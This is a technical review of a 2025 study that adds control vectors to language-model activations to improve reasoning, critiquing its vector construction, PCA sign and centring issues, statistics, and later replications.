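# The 2025 study by Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich on control vectors and reasoning in language models

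## What is a control vector, and how did the authors build one for reasoning?

In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) tested whether a language model does better on reasoning tasks when they add a fixed list of numbers to its internal state as it runs, without further training. Accuracy rose slightly on an inductive, a deductive and a mathematical task. They concluded that a model's reasoning performance can be adjusted in the same way as other features of its output, such as emotional tone.

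This list of numbers is called a control vector, or steering vector. Using one is a form of representation engineering, which Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, distinguish from prompting and fine-tuning because it acts directly on a model's internal representations. Researchers had already used such vectors to make a model sound happier or more honest, so Højer does not present the result as revolutionary in *Improving reasoning in language models via representation engineering*, a short piece for general readers. The result is of interest because of the wider debate about machine intelligence. Højer thinks the results suggest that reasoning is not different in kind from the rest of a model's processing, although people in that debate often assume it is. How strongly the results support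 this view depends on what the vector contains, and therefore on how the authors built it.

### The residual stream and the intervention

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of a few thousand numbers and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens (the attention step), processes the result (the feed-forward step, or MLP) and adds its output to the vector. This vector is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are the model's activations there. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

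Since every layer reads from the same stream, a change halfway up reaches all the layers above it. Højer and colleagues write a single layer, with their change included, as

$$\mathbf{y}_\ell = \text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{x}_\ell + \text{Att}(\mathbf{x}_\ell))$$

$$\mathbf{x}_{\ell+1} = \text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{y}_\ell + \text{MLP}(\mathbf{y}_\ell)) + \mathbf{c}_\ell \cdot \alpha$$

where x is the activation entering layer ℓ and LayerNorm is a step that rescales a vector to a standard size. Delete the last term and what remains is an ordinary transformer layer. The last term is the whole intervention: the control vector c times the steering strength α. At α = 0 the model runs as usual, and a negative α pushes the other way. In code this comes to about one extra line inside the loop over layers, as vgel, in *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, shows in a tutorial on the technique.

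The procedure produces a vector for every layer, but the authors apply only the middle layer's vector, because earlier work at Anthropic found that changing a middle layer was enough to alter outputs strongly. They test values of α from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on two small models, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, and a wider range, −3 to 3, on the larger Mistral-7B-Instruct.

### Three formulas

All three of their recipes for c begin in the same way. The model processes a set of task examples, and the researchers record the activation at the last token after each layer. Write H(P) for that activation on a prompt P. The simplest recipe is to average:

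$$\mathbf{c}_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{i=1}^{|P|} H_\ell(P_i)$$

The mean activation over reasoning problems is a crude control vector. It consists largely of what all inputs share, because a language model's average activation is far from zero on almost any text. It is also about as long as a single activation, so α = 1 adds roughly a second activation to the one already there.

Subtraction gets rid of the shared part. A contrastive pair is a positive example and a negative one. The second recipe takes the difference d between the two activations in each pair and averages it over all N pairs:

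$$\mathbf{d}_i = H_\ell(P_i^{+}) - H_\ell(P_i^{-}), \qquad \mathbf{c}_\ell = \frac{\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{d}_N}{N}$$

Højer and colleagues credit *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) for the use of contrasts and for the third recipe below. One of that paper's set-ups prompts a chat model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and then a dishonest person making the same statements. The difference between the two runs should mostly reflect honesty, because whatever they have in common cancels out.

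The third recipe feeds the same differences to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most:

$$\mathbf{c}_\ell = \text{PCA}\left(\left\{ H_\ell(P_i^{+}) - H_\ell(P_i^{-}) \right\}\right)_{(1)}$$

The subscript (1) means the first principal component. Højer and colleagues reason that the contrast between good and poor examples should account for much of the variation, so the first component should roughly line up with it. PCA returns a vector of length 1, which would be tiny compared with an activation, so they multiply it by the typical length of the activations in their training data. This makes α easier to compare with α in the first recipe, but it loses information about how far apart the good and poor examples are, which the length of a mean difference reflects. The rescaled component is as long as a typical activation even if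 the examples barely differ.

The main results in the paper come from the PCA version, though other researchers have tended to prefer the mean. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of steering methods, includes a theorem that the mean of differences is the optimal vector for moving negative examples towards positive ones. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts the mean as the simpler and well-supported option. The mean also has a practical advantage, because shuffling which negative example goes with which positive one leaves it unchanged but can change the principal component. Pairing matters little when the two halves of a pair match naturally, like the honest and dishonest versions of one statement, but a solved problem has no such natural partner.

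Zou and colleagues give two cautions that bear on reasoning. They consider it a drawback that a fixed vector shifts the activations in the same direction whatever the input, and in their tests, differences computed separately for each input worked significantly better. They also say that "multi-step functions" may need a more complex way of collecting activations than their simple one. For processes such as lying, they read the activations at every token of the model's response, whereas Højer and colleagues read one token per example.

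### What counts as poor reasoning?

The opposite of a happy prompt is a sad one, and the two can otherwise match word for word. To keep prompts matched in this way, vgel contrasted "high on psychedelic drugs" with the odd phrase "sober from psychedelic drugs", because plain "sober" would have mixed the idea of alcohol into the vector. The opposite of a correctly solved problem is much less clear, and Højer and colleagues considered three options.

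Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich first tried asking the model for a wrong answer, but dropped the idea during testing. A model that gives a wrong answer on request has followed its instructions and may have had to work out the right answer to avoid giving it, which might count as good reasoning.

They then used the model's own errors as negative examples. Of the three sources of negatives, this one comes closest to isolating reasoning, because both sides of the contrast are real attempts at the same kind of task. But some "errors" are only unexpected answers. If John and Mary go to the store and John gives the groceries to someone, "Carl" is a possible continuation, though only "Mary" counts as correct. The problems a model fails also differ from those it solves. They may be longer, use rarer words, or have answers the model tends not to choose. A vector built from this contrast can capture any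 of these differences along with whatever the model does differently when it succeeds. Højer and colleagues suggest balancing the answers among the positive examples, which guards against a bias towards one answer but not against the other differences.

The last source of negatives is strings of 75 random characters, which have nothing to do with reasoning. Højer and colleagues concede that these supply no natural contrast, only "a point of reference", but report that in practice they work better than the plain average. That is plausible, since subtracting the activations for random strings removes what the model computes for any input. But a solved problem also differs from a random string in being English, in having the layout of the task and in ending with a sensible answer. The vector may well encode "coherent task text", with sound reasoning a small part of it or no part. Subtracting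 the activations for random strings from those for unsolved problems would probably give a similar vector. Comparing the two vectors would test this directly, but Højer and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

A baseline closer to the reasoning examples than random strings was possible. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common fallback for cases without matched negatives, which is to subtract the mean over the full dataset from the mean over the examples that show the behaviour. Applied to solved problems, this would cancel out the English and the task layout. Zou and colleagues recommend PCA on paired differences when the two members of each pair differ only in the target concept, but a solved problem and a random string differ in much more than reasoning.

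### Where in the text the activations come from

Another problem, apparent only from the appendix, affects the two short-answer tasks, which are naming the person who receives an object and making a simple deduction about which animals fear which. Højer and colleagues join each question to its correct answer in a single string and record the activation at the last token, so the model has already read the answer. If the string ends in "gave the groceries to Mary", the activation at "Mary" reflects that word and the model's preparation for whatever follows, while the model chooses "Mary" over "John" one token earlier, at "to".

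At test time the model gets only the question and has to make that choice. The authors take the vector from a state after the answer and apply it before the model has produced one. The vector could still help, for example by making the model more likely to produce the sort of word that ends these strings. But it is hard to describe it as a record of the model reasoning. The abstract's phrase, "the model's typical state when correctly solving a task", fits a mathematics problem with written-out steps better than it fits these two tasks.

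### A weakness in the PCA formula

PCA can miss the contrast even when the contrastive pairs are perfect, and a two-dimensional example helps explain why. Suppose an activation had only two coordinates, a horizontal one for soundness of reasoning and a vertical one for something irrelevant, such as the length of the problem. Three pairs give the differences (2,0), (2,1) and (2,−1). In each pair, the sound example is two units to the right of the poor one, while the vertical difference varies around zero. The mean difference is (2,0), which points exactly along the contrast.

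The result of PCA depends on whether spread is measured from the origin or from the mean. Measured from the origin, the squared horizontal coordinates add up to 12 and the vertical ones to 2, so the first component is (1,0), the direction of the contrast. But the textbook definition, which *Representation Learning* (2012) follows, makes the principal components the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and covariance measures spread around the mean. Standard PCA therefore first subtracts the mean, (2,0), from every difference, which removes the contrast the pairs were meant to isolate. This leaves (0,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), whose spread is entirely vertical, so the first component is (0,1), perpendicular to the contrast.

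In *Two bugs in repeng*, bamdad found this problem in repeng, the library that vgel wrote for making control vectors. bamdad kept the positive prompt fixed ("Tell me about oceans.") and varied the negative over a list of baseline words. At every layer, the resulting PCA vector had exactly the direction of the first component of the negatives alone, so it had almost nothing to do with oceans. PCA vectors from separate halves of the data agreed poorly, scoring roughly 0.1 to 0.4, while difference-of-means vectors scored about 0.98. bamdad makes no claim about the library's normal use, in which the positive prompts vary too. Centring does not always remove the contrast; with differences of (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0), PCA would still recover it, because its strength varies from pair to pair.

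One simple remedy, which Zou and colleagues use for processes such as lying, is to multiply the differences by (−1)^i, which flips the sign of every other one. In the example this gives (−2,0), (2,1) and (−2,1), and the first component is then within about eight degrees of (1,0), whether or not the differences are centred. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers a variant that measures both members of each pair from their midpoint, which recovers (1,0) exactly in the example.

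The formula that Højer and colleagues give omits the alternating factor. They mention "a standard PCA implementation" only to explain why its output has length 1, and they do not specify whether it centres the differences, as standard implementations generally do. This is a concern, but the code may flip the differences even if the formula omits this step. If the code centres the differences without flipping them, the random-string vectors need a different interpretation from the one above. Centring would remove the average gap between task text and gibberish, and the component would follow whatever varies most among the problems and the strings, perhaps the name at the end.

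### Which way is up?

A principal component defines a line but not which way along it is positive. If v is a valid answer, so is −v, and which one the software returns is arbitrary. *EasySteer* chooses the sign by projecting the positive and negative examples onto v and reversing v if the positives score lower on average. Zou and colleagues also use labelled examples to fix the sign. In the two-dimensional example, this check would also show that the component has missed the contrast, because the positives and negatives have the same average score along (0,1).

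Højer and colleagues don't describe a step for aligning the sign of the principal component. They test negative and positive values of α to see where accuracy rises, and on the mathematics problems the best value was negative. That sign has no meaning for an unaligned principal component, because if the software had returned −c instead of c, the same improvement would have appeared at a positive α. With a mean-difference vector, a negative best value would be strange, because it would mean that the model improved when pushed away from its state on solved problems.

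## How large were the gains, and how strong is the evidence for them?

Højer and colleagues plot accuracy against α and describe the gains with words such as "slight", but their text gives no numerical accuracies. A slight gain is hard to tell from chance with a few hundred test questions, especially after trying many values of α.

### The tasks and the scoring

The inductive task is indirect object identification (IOI). The authors generated 2,000 items in each of four conditions. In the ABBA condition, the opening sentence names the recipient first ("Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to"). The BABA condition reverses the names ("John and Mary went to the store"), and both orders also have a long version. The authors call the task inductive because other continuations are possible, though a model can solve it by picking the name that has occurred only once.

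Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich tested deduction with the 2,000 items in task 15 of bAbI, a collection of simple reasoning tests. Each passage lists facts such as "Mice are afraid of wolves" and "Gertrude is a mouse", mixed with facts about other animals, and the model has to name what Gertrude is afraid of. For both IOI and bAbI, they built the vectors from 80% of the items and tested them on the other 20%, which left 400 test items for bAbI and 400 for each IOI condition.

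The mathematical task is GSM8K, a set of school word problems. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total, 72. The authors derived the vectors from 400 prompts but do not give the number of problems in the test set.

On GSM8K, the model writes out its working and the authors extract the final answer. On the other two tasks, they compare only the scores the model assigns to every answer in the dataset, and count an item as correct if the right answer scores highest. This method is fair to small models, which often surround a correct answer with extra words, but it also allows a vector to raise accuracy by correcting a bias. If a model chose "wolf" too often on bAbI, for example, a vector that lowered the score for "wolf" would fix some items without improving the model's deduction.

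### What changed

| Model and task | Accuracy | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, IOI | Slight rise at positive α | Slight fall; sharp fall towards α = −1 | Fairly stable at positive α, erratic at negative α |
| Pythia-2.8B, IOI | Slight rise in most conditions | Slight fall | Quadratic |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, bAbI | Rise | Slight rise | Quadratic |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | Rise at negative α, with a jagged curve | Tends to move with KL divergence | Unlike the curves for the other tasks |

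No model was tested on all three tasks, because the Pythia models did too poorly on bAbI and GSM8K to be worth steering on them, and IOI was too easy for Mistral.

For the Pythia models, the authors built the vector from the ABBA condition alone and applied it to all four conditions. With Pythia-2.8B, it helped mostly in the two BABA conditions. They infer that the vector carries information about the position of the name the model should produce. That could well help on IOI, but preferring a name in a certain position is very different from reasoning. The vector may also have helped less on ABBA simply because the model already did well there and had less room to improve.

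The most interesting result is that the vectors transferred between tasks. A vector built from bAbI raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K almost exactly as much as GSM8K's own vector did, and a GSM8K vector helped on bAbI. Because naming an animal and working through a sum seem to have little in common, Højer and colleagues conclude that the vectors capture something about how the model processes reasoning tasks in general.

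They may be right, but the transfer has other possible explanations. Both vectors might represent coherent task text, as vectors built against random characters probably do. Or adding any vector of this size might shift Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K up or down, in which case a vector from another task would do as well as one from GSM8K. Adding random vectors of the same length would test the last explanation directly, but the authors describe no such control.

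### Three answers that steering changed

One GSM8K problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. Without steering, Mistral correctly restates that the robe takes "half that much white fiber", but then treats this as half a bolt, writing the total as 2 + (1/2) and answering 2.5. With steering at α = −2.6, the text is the same until the model extends that restatement with "which is 1 bolt of white fiber". It then adds 2 and 1 to get the correct answer, 3.

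The same α also corrected the model's answer to a problem about a candle that burns from 1 pm to 5 pm and melts by 2 centimetres an hour. The unsteered model counts five hours and answers 10 centimetres, while the steered model counts four and answers 8.

Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich give an example of the steered model failing at α = 3. In the problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in its second, and 30% fewer than that in its third. The unsteered model multiplies 180 by 0.7 to get 126 and reaches the correct total, 366. The steered model correctly sets up the equivalent expression, 180 − (0.3 × 180), but miscalculates the result as 120, so its total is 360.

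These examples show that Mistral can still write coherent solutions under fairly strong steering. They are much weaker evidence that steering improves reasoning, because almost any disturbance will correct some answers and spoil others. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, counted both kinds of change in a small model that they had trained on arithmetic puzzles. In one comparison on 256 test problems, a mean-difference vector corrected 5 answers and spoiled 4, so someone who saw only the corrections would have thought that it worked. The same counts for Mistral on GSM8K would be more useful than the worked examples, but Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich do not give them.

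### How large a gain could chance produce?

A test set is a sample of the questions that the researchers might have asked, so a measured accuracy differs somewhat from the model's true accuracy. The standard error gives the typical size of that difference. For n independent questions and accuracy p it is √(p(1 − p)/n), a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting with every score. With 400 test items and 50% accuracy it comes to

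$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} = 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points. For the difference between two scores from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be √2 times as large, about 3.5 points, and a gain would have to reach about 7 points to pass the usual 95% threshold.

That threshold is too strict here because the steered and unsteered models answer the same questions. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so comparing the two question by question removes much of the noise. Only the questions whose outcome changes matter. If steering corrects b answers out of n and spoils c, the gain is (b − c)/n, and if steering has no real effect, the standard error of that gain is roughly √(b + c)/n. For example, if steering corrected 14 answers out of 400 and spoiled 6, the gain would be 2 percentage points with a standard error of 1.1, and chance alone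 would produce a gain at least that large about 6% of the time. Højer and colleagues had the data for this calculation, but they report no error bars.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. IOI items are copies of one template with different names, places and objects, so 400 of them probably carry less information than 400 unrelated questions. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

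The GSM8K results are the hardest to judge because the size of the test set is unknown. If Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich split their 400 prompts 80/20, as they did with the other datasets, they tested on only 80 problems, and the standard error of a single score near 50% would be 5.6 points. Written solutions add noise because one different word early on can change everything after it. For a coding test with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that the smallest detectable difference between two models is about 11 points when they answer separate questions, 8 when they are compared question by question on the same set, and between 2 and 4 when several answers to each question are also averaged.

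The jumps between neighbouring α values on the jagged GSM8K curve give a rough estimate of the noise, because accuracy should vary fairly smoothly with α if a vector changes a model's ability gradually. The authors instead interpret the jaggedness as a sign that the model's representations are not very robust to steering. On either interpretation, a peak is weak evidence of a gain unless it stands well above the jumps around it.

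For the short-answer tasks, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich also recorded the average probability of the correct answer, which is less noisy than accuracy. Scoring each item as right or wrong discards information, and in Miller's example with true-or-false questions it triples the variance. For Pythia-2.8B, the average probability of the correct answer rose with α, but they call the change "minute". The vector could have a real but very shallow effect by tipping near-ties. Accuracy could then rise by more than the average probability does, because an item that moves from 49% to 51% counts as a whole extra correct answer.

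### The best of many values of α

Højer and colleagues built their vectors on training items and measured accuracy on separate test items, so the test answers could not leak into the vectors. But they don't describe a third set of items for choosing α. They ran the test at every α in their range (21 values for the Pythia models) and then discussed the "optimal" one.

Choosing the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the gain. If 20 values of α had no real effect and each measured gain had an independent error of 1.1 points, as in the example above, the largest gain would average about 2 points. Neighbouring values of α produce similar answers, so there are fewer than 20 independent tries, but even five would give an average best gain of 1.3 points. The noise is probably larger on GSM8K, which would make the overstatement larger too. The best α differed between models and tasks, in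 both sign and size. Noise in the selection could cause this, but so could the arbitrary sign of a principal component.

The remedy is to choose α on one set of questions and measure the gain on another. Raj (2026) did this in *How Far Can You Steer?* for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four models, including a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Raj used one set of examples to build the vectors and others to choose the layer and α, then tested the fixed settings on fresh data with paired confidence intervals. The effects on the traits held up well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the selection and test data.

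Small differences in accuracy were much harder to confirm. Raj selected settings that were expected to lower the model's accuracy by no more than one percentage point on any of three general benchmarks. On fresh data, only 37.5% of these settings still changed the trait and stayed within the limit. The criterion was strict, because the lower end of each confidence interval had to stay within the limit, but each benchmark had well over 1,000 fresh questions. A slight gain on 400 items, with α chosen on those same items, is far less reliable.

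Raj also found that the real vectors did substantially better than random vectors of equal length and vectors built from shuffled labels. The 2025 results don't show whether this is also true for reasoning.

### Entropy did not behave as expected

Besides accuracy, Højer and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher the more widely a model spreads its probability across possible answers. They expected entropy to fall wherever accuracy improved, because the model would give the correct answer more probability. Entropy fell slightly for the Pythia models, but on bAbI, Mistral's entropy rose slightly as its accuracy improved.

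This counts against their account of what the vector does, though not necessarily against the gain. Their expectation holds for a model that already leans towards the right answer. But if a model gives the wrong one of two answers a probability of 90% and steering lowers this to 45%, the model now gets the item right while its entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.99 bits. A vector that weakens a confident bias towards the wrong answer would therefore raise both accuracy and entropy. Falling entropy is not a sign of success either. For Pythia-1.4B, it fell most sharply towards α = −1, where the authors suspect that the vector was pushing probability onto a particular wrong token.

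### Why KL divergence grows quadratically

The authors also tracked KL divergence, which measures how far the steered model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. They expected it to grow linearly with α. For Pythia-2.8B on IOI and Mistral on bAbI it grew quadratically, so doubling α roughly quadrupled it. Almost any vector produces the same curve when α is near zero, so this growth is not specific to reasoning.

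To see why, write P for the original probabilities and P_α for the steered ones. A model gets its probabilities by exponentiating the score z of each token and dividing by the total. For a small α, steering changes the score of token i from z_i to about z_i + αg_i, where g_i measures how strongly that score responds to the vector. Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\alpha) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{P_{\alpha,i}} = \log\left(\sum_i P_i\, e^{\alpha g_i}\right) - \alpha \sum_i P_i\, g_i$$

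For small α, the logarithm is approximately α times the average of g plus ½α² times its variance, both weighted by P. The last term in the formula subtracts α times the same average, so the linear part cancels:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\,\text{Var}_P(g)$$

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses a shorter argument to explain the missing linear term for language models that generate text by diffusion. KL divergence is never negative and is zero at α = 0, so that point is a minimum, where a smooth curve has zero slope.

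In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the same half-variance formula for vectors added just before the output layer. *FishBack* (2026) gives the corresponding quadratic form for vectors added at an intermediate layer, where Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich added theirs.

The formula applies whether the vector represents reasoning, joy or nothing, provided that the scores respond smoothly. The one exception is a vector that moves every token's score by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) measured a closely related quantity, the increase in a model's prediction error on ordinary web text. They also found U-shaped curves around α = 0 when steering towards joy, depression and evil.

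The quadratic approximation holds only near α = 0. If two answers are equally likely and steering raises one score by α and lowers the other by α, the KL divergence is 0.005 at α = 0.1 and 0.020 at α = 0.2, four times as much. At α = 3 the quadratic formula predicts 4.5, but the true value is 2.3. The curve is almost a straight line by then, so the linear growth that the authors expected does occur in this example, but only far from zero.

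Departures from the quadratic curve are more informative than the curve itself. The curve is symmetrical near α = 0, but Pythia-1.4B's values were stable at positive α and erratic at negative α. This suggests that negative steering had already pushed the model outside the range where the quadratic approximation works.

### The authors' own reservations

Højer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few models, all smaller than the leading systems of the time. They also see an advantage in their choice, since the Pythia models were made for studying how language models work, and testing several sizes let them look for changes with scale. Larger models responded differently to a given α. The authors leave open whether this is because larger models are more robust or because one middle layer is a smaller part of a larger model.

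Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich also suspect that IOI may be too simple to bring out a general representation of reasoning, although its simplicity makes the results clearer by limiting the kinds of error a model can make. They present their contrastive pairs as first steps and ask for further work on how best to derive the vectors. They cannot rule out that the models had seen some of the test material in training.

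Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich are careful not to define reasoning, and their abstract refers to a model's "perceived reasoning ability". Their stated limitations do not cover the choice of α, the lack of a random-vector control, or the possibility that the gains arose by chance. But the code is public, so other researchers could repeat the GSM8K test with α fixed in advance and random vectors for comparison.

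## Have later studies found similar gains?

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2025 experiments, although Højer and colleagues released their code and instructions for running it. The later evidence comes from tests of similar vectors on other models. Most of the gains are between zero and three percentage points, and those from better-controlled tests tend to be near the lower end of that range.

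The closest work to a replication repeats a different study, in which Hong and colleagues contrasted questions that need reasoning with questions a model can answer from memory. A participant in a 2025 training camp built a vector from this contrast for the small model Llama-3.2-1B and described the results in *run time steering can surpass post training reasoning task*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The model did best when the vector was added at layer 6. It then outperformed its instruction-tuned version on reasoning questions and came close to the 23% scored by a model fine-tuned for reasoning. The participant lists random vectors among the missing controls, a gap the original study shares.

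### Steering base models towards worked solutions

Wang, Ma and Xu (2026), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, tested two of the original methods for making control vectors on four base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They credit the mean difference method to Højer and colleagues, although the 2025 study's main results came from the PCA version. They applied both vectors at a fixed strength of 1. The last column gives the results of their own method.

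| Model (GSM8K accuracy) | Unsteered | Mean difference | PCA | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.32% | 13.42% | 14.52% | 17.24% |
| Gemma-7B | 21.62% | 23.64% | 24.72% | 28.79% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 49.26% | 50.63% | 49.74% | 51.33% |
| Phi-1.5 | 5.69% | 5.43% | 5.84% | 6.74% |

The standard GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems. If Wang and colleagues used all of them, Mistral's gain of 3.2 points with PCA would be about two and a half standard errors, even without a question-by-question comparison. With PCA, Qwen1.5-4B would have gained about six correct answers and Phi-1.5 about two, which chance could easily produce.

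Even Mistral's gain may come from writing out steps rather than from better reasoning. To build the contrastive pairs, Wang and colleagues sampled several answers from Mistral to each training problem and had GPT-4 sort them. Correct answers with explicit steps became the positives, while direct answers and irrelevant text became the negatives. The vector therefore points towards writing out the working. Their test prompt gave only the question and the word "Answer", so the vector could help for the same reason that asking for steps would. Their comparison does not include a prompt that asks for steps.

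The differences between tasks fit this explanation. Averaged over the four models, the PCA vector added 2.1 points on four mathematics tests, where written steps are especially useful, and 0.9 points on four tests of commonsense and logic. Højer and colleagues steered Mistral-7B-Instruct, which already wrote out its working without a vector and so had much less to gain in this way. The result for base Mistral is therefore only weak support for Højer and colleagues' result.

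Wang and colleagues argue that adding one vector at a fixed strength ignores differences between inputs and does nothing to keep activations within their normal range. They tested this with another kind of control vector, taken from a classifier trained to distinguish the two kinds of answer. Accuracy rose up to a strength of about 2, then fell sharply below the unsteered score as the generated text became incoherent.

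Their alternative works out a separate change for each activation. A small neural network f estimates the probability that an activation h belongs to a step-by-step answer. Where that probability is below one half, the method searches for a new activation that maximises

$$\log f(\mathbf{h}) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{h}_0 \rVert^2$$

where h₀ is the original activation. The first term pulls towards step-by-step answers and the second penalises distance from the starting point, with λ setting the balance. The search takes up to 200 small steps and stops once f passes 0.9, so it costs far more than adding a vector.

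This method beat both control vectors on GSM8K for every model. But it also targets step-by-step writing, and when Wang and colleagues raised the stopping threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, Mistral's accuracy and the amount of reasoning it wrote both rose. They report Mistral's score with the new method as 17.24% in the main comparison but 18.24% in two later ones. They don't explain the difference, which is about a third as large as the whole PCA gain.

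### Can a vector disturb arithmetic?

Liang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, cite the 2025 paper and describe such improvements as small compared with those from fine-tuning a model's weights. They did not test control vectors, and their results do little to support this judgement. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that reduces the computation needed, raised GSM8K accuracy by 0 to 1.1 points across their five models. These models already scored between 80% and 96.5%, which left little room for any method to improve them.

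Their more useful contribution is to explain how changing a model's activations can make it worse at mathematics. They studied representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns to rescale the activations and add a vector to them. On GSM8K, a standard version of ReFT lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 80.0% to 73.8%.

Earlier research had found that a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on activations, can read the value of a number from them. Such a probe estimates the number as P = N·h + d, where N is a learned direction and d a constant. If an intervention adds a vector a to the activation, the estimate becomes

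$$\hat{P} = \mathbf{N}\cdot(\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{a}) + d = P + \mathbf{N}\cdot\mathbf{a}$$

If N·a were 5, for instance, the probe's estimate for 5,555 would be 5,560. Only a vector at right angles to N leaves the estimate unchanged. Liang and colleagues argue that the errors build up because ReFT changes the activations at every layer and for every token the model generates.

Liang and colleagues tested whether the model's own arithmetic depends on this direction by pushing activations along it while the model added four-digit numbers. Stronger pushes caused more errors, with more than five per thousand sums once the size of the push exceeded 0.04. More than 1,000 of ReFT's changes exceeded 0.04 along the same direction. Liang and colleagues link the disturbance to 21 errors in which the model confused or forgot key figures, 18.4% of all the errors they counted. The addition test is good evidence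 that such a push can cause mistakes, but the link to those 21 errors is weaker because a model can also lose track of a figure for other reasons.

They also found that ReFT caused models to begin solutions with poor steps. When an unmodified Llama model continued from the first 64 tokens of a ReFT solution, its accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 53.4% when it started from scratch. To correct this, they trained on the openings of solutions, intervened only on the first tokens and limited the size of the added vector. With these changes, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 82.8% on GSM8K. Without the size limit, it scored 80.0%, no better than the original model.

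The same algebra applies to a control vector. It is unknown whether the 2025 study's vectors had a large component along the number direction. Mistral miscalculated a subtraction in the download problem at α = 3. Such a component would produce this kind of error, but a single example could have many causes.

### Random vectors of the same length

*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) includes the control that the 2025 paper lacks. It concerns vision-language models, which developers make by training an existing language model to process images. This training can weaken the model's reasoning on text, and the researchers tried to restore it with vectors from the original language model.

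The two halves of each of their pairs differ much less than solved problems and random characters do. Both contain the same question and correct answer, but only one includes the written reasoning between them. The researchers subtracted the activations at the answer tokens and averaged the differences. They used 100 training examples to choose the layer for each benchmark, fixed the strength at 1 and tested on separate questions. As a control, they replaced each reasoning vector with a random one of equal length at the same layer.

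Across six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 66.6% unsteered, 66.4% with random vectors and 68.3% with reasoning vectors. For InternVL2.5, the averages were 67.8%, 66.1% and 69.0%. The average gain from reasoning vectors across the two models was 1.45 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 2.45. On GSM8K, reasoning vectors raised the two models' scores by 2.0 and 1.0 points, while random vectors changed them by no more than 0.1 points.

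This is the best evidence that the direction of a reasoning vector matters. The unsteered models were also prompted to reason step by step, so the gain is harder to attribute to writing out steps than the gain Wang and colleagues found. The comparison still slightly favours the reasoning vectors, because the researchers chose the layers that suited those vectors and did not do the same for the random ones. They also report only one random-vector score per benchmark, without showing how much scores vary between random draws. Vectors built from shuffled labels, which Raj used for other traits, would be a harder test because they resemble real control vectors more closely than random noise does.

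The gain of 1.45 points also came from steering with vectors taken from a different model's activations. Højer and colleagues took their vectors from the same model they steered. When the later study did this with vision-language models, the gain was 0.70 points, with an interval from 0.12 to 1.28. That gain seems to be real, but a test set of 400 questions would be far too small to detect it reliably.

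### Deduction, induction and abduction

If a model had one general direction for reasoning, vectors for different kinds of reasoning should resemble each other. In *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang and Lei (2026) built separate vectors for deduction (deciding whether a statement follows from premises), induction (finding a rule that fits several facts) and abduction (choosing the more plausible explanation). They gave the model a strong and a weak prompt for each problem and kept the pairs in which the model succeeded only with the strong prompt. They averaged the activations over each response, trained a linear probe to separate successes from failures, and used the probe's weights as the vector.

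With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vectors raised accuracy from 48.95% to 55.22% on deduction and from 32.27% to 39.19% on abduction. The induction score, which measures how closely the model's rule matches the wording of a reference answer, rose from 26.36 to 27.13. Accuracy rose less with Gemma-2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B, by between 0.5 and 2.1 points.

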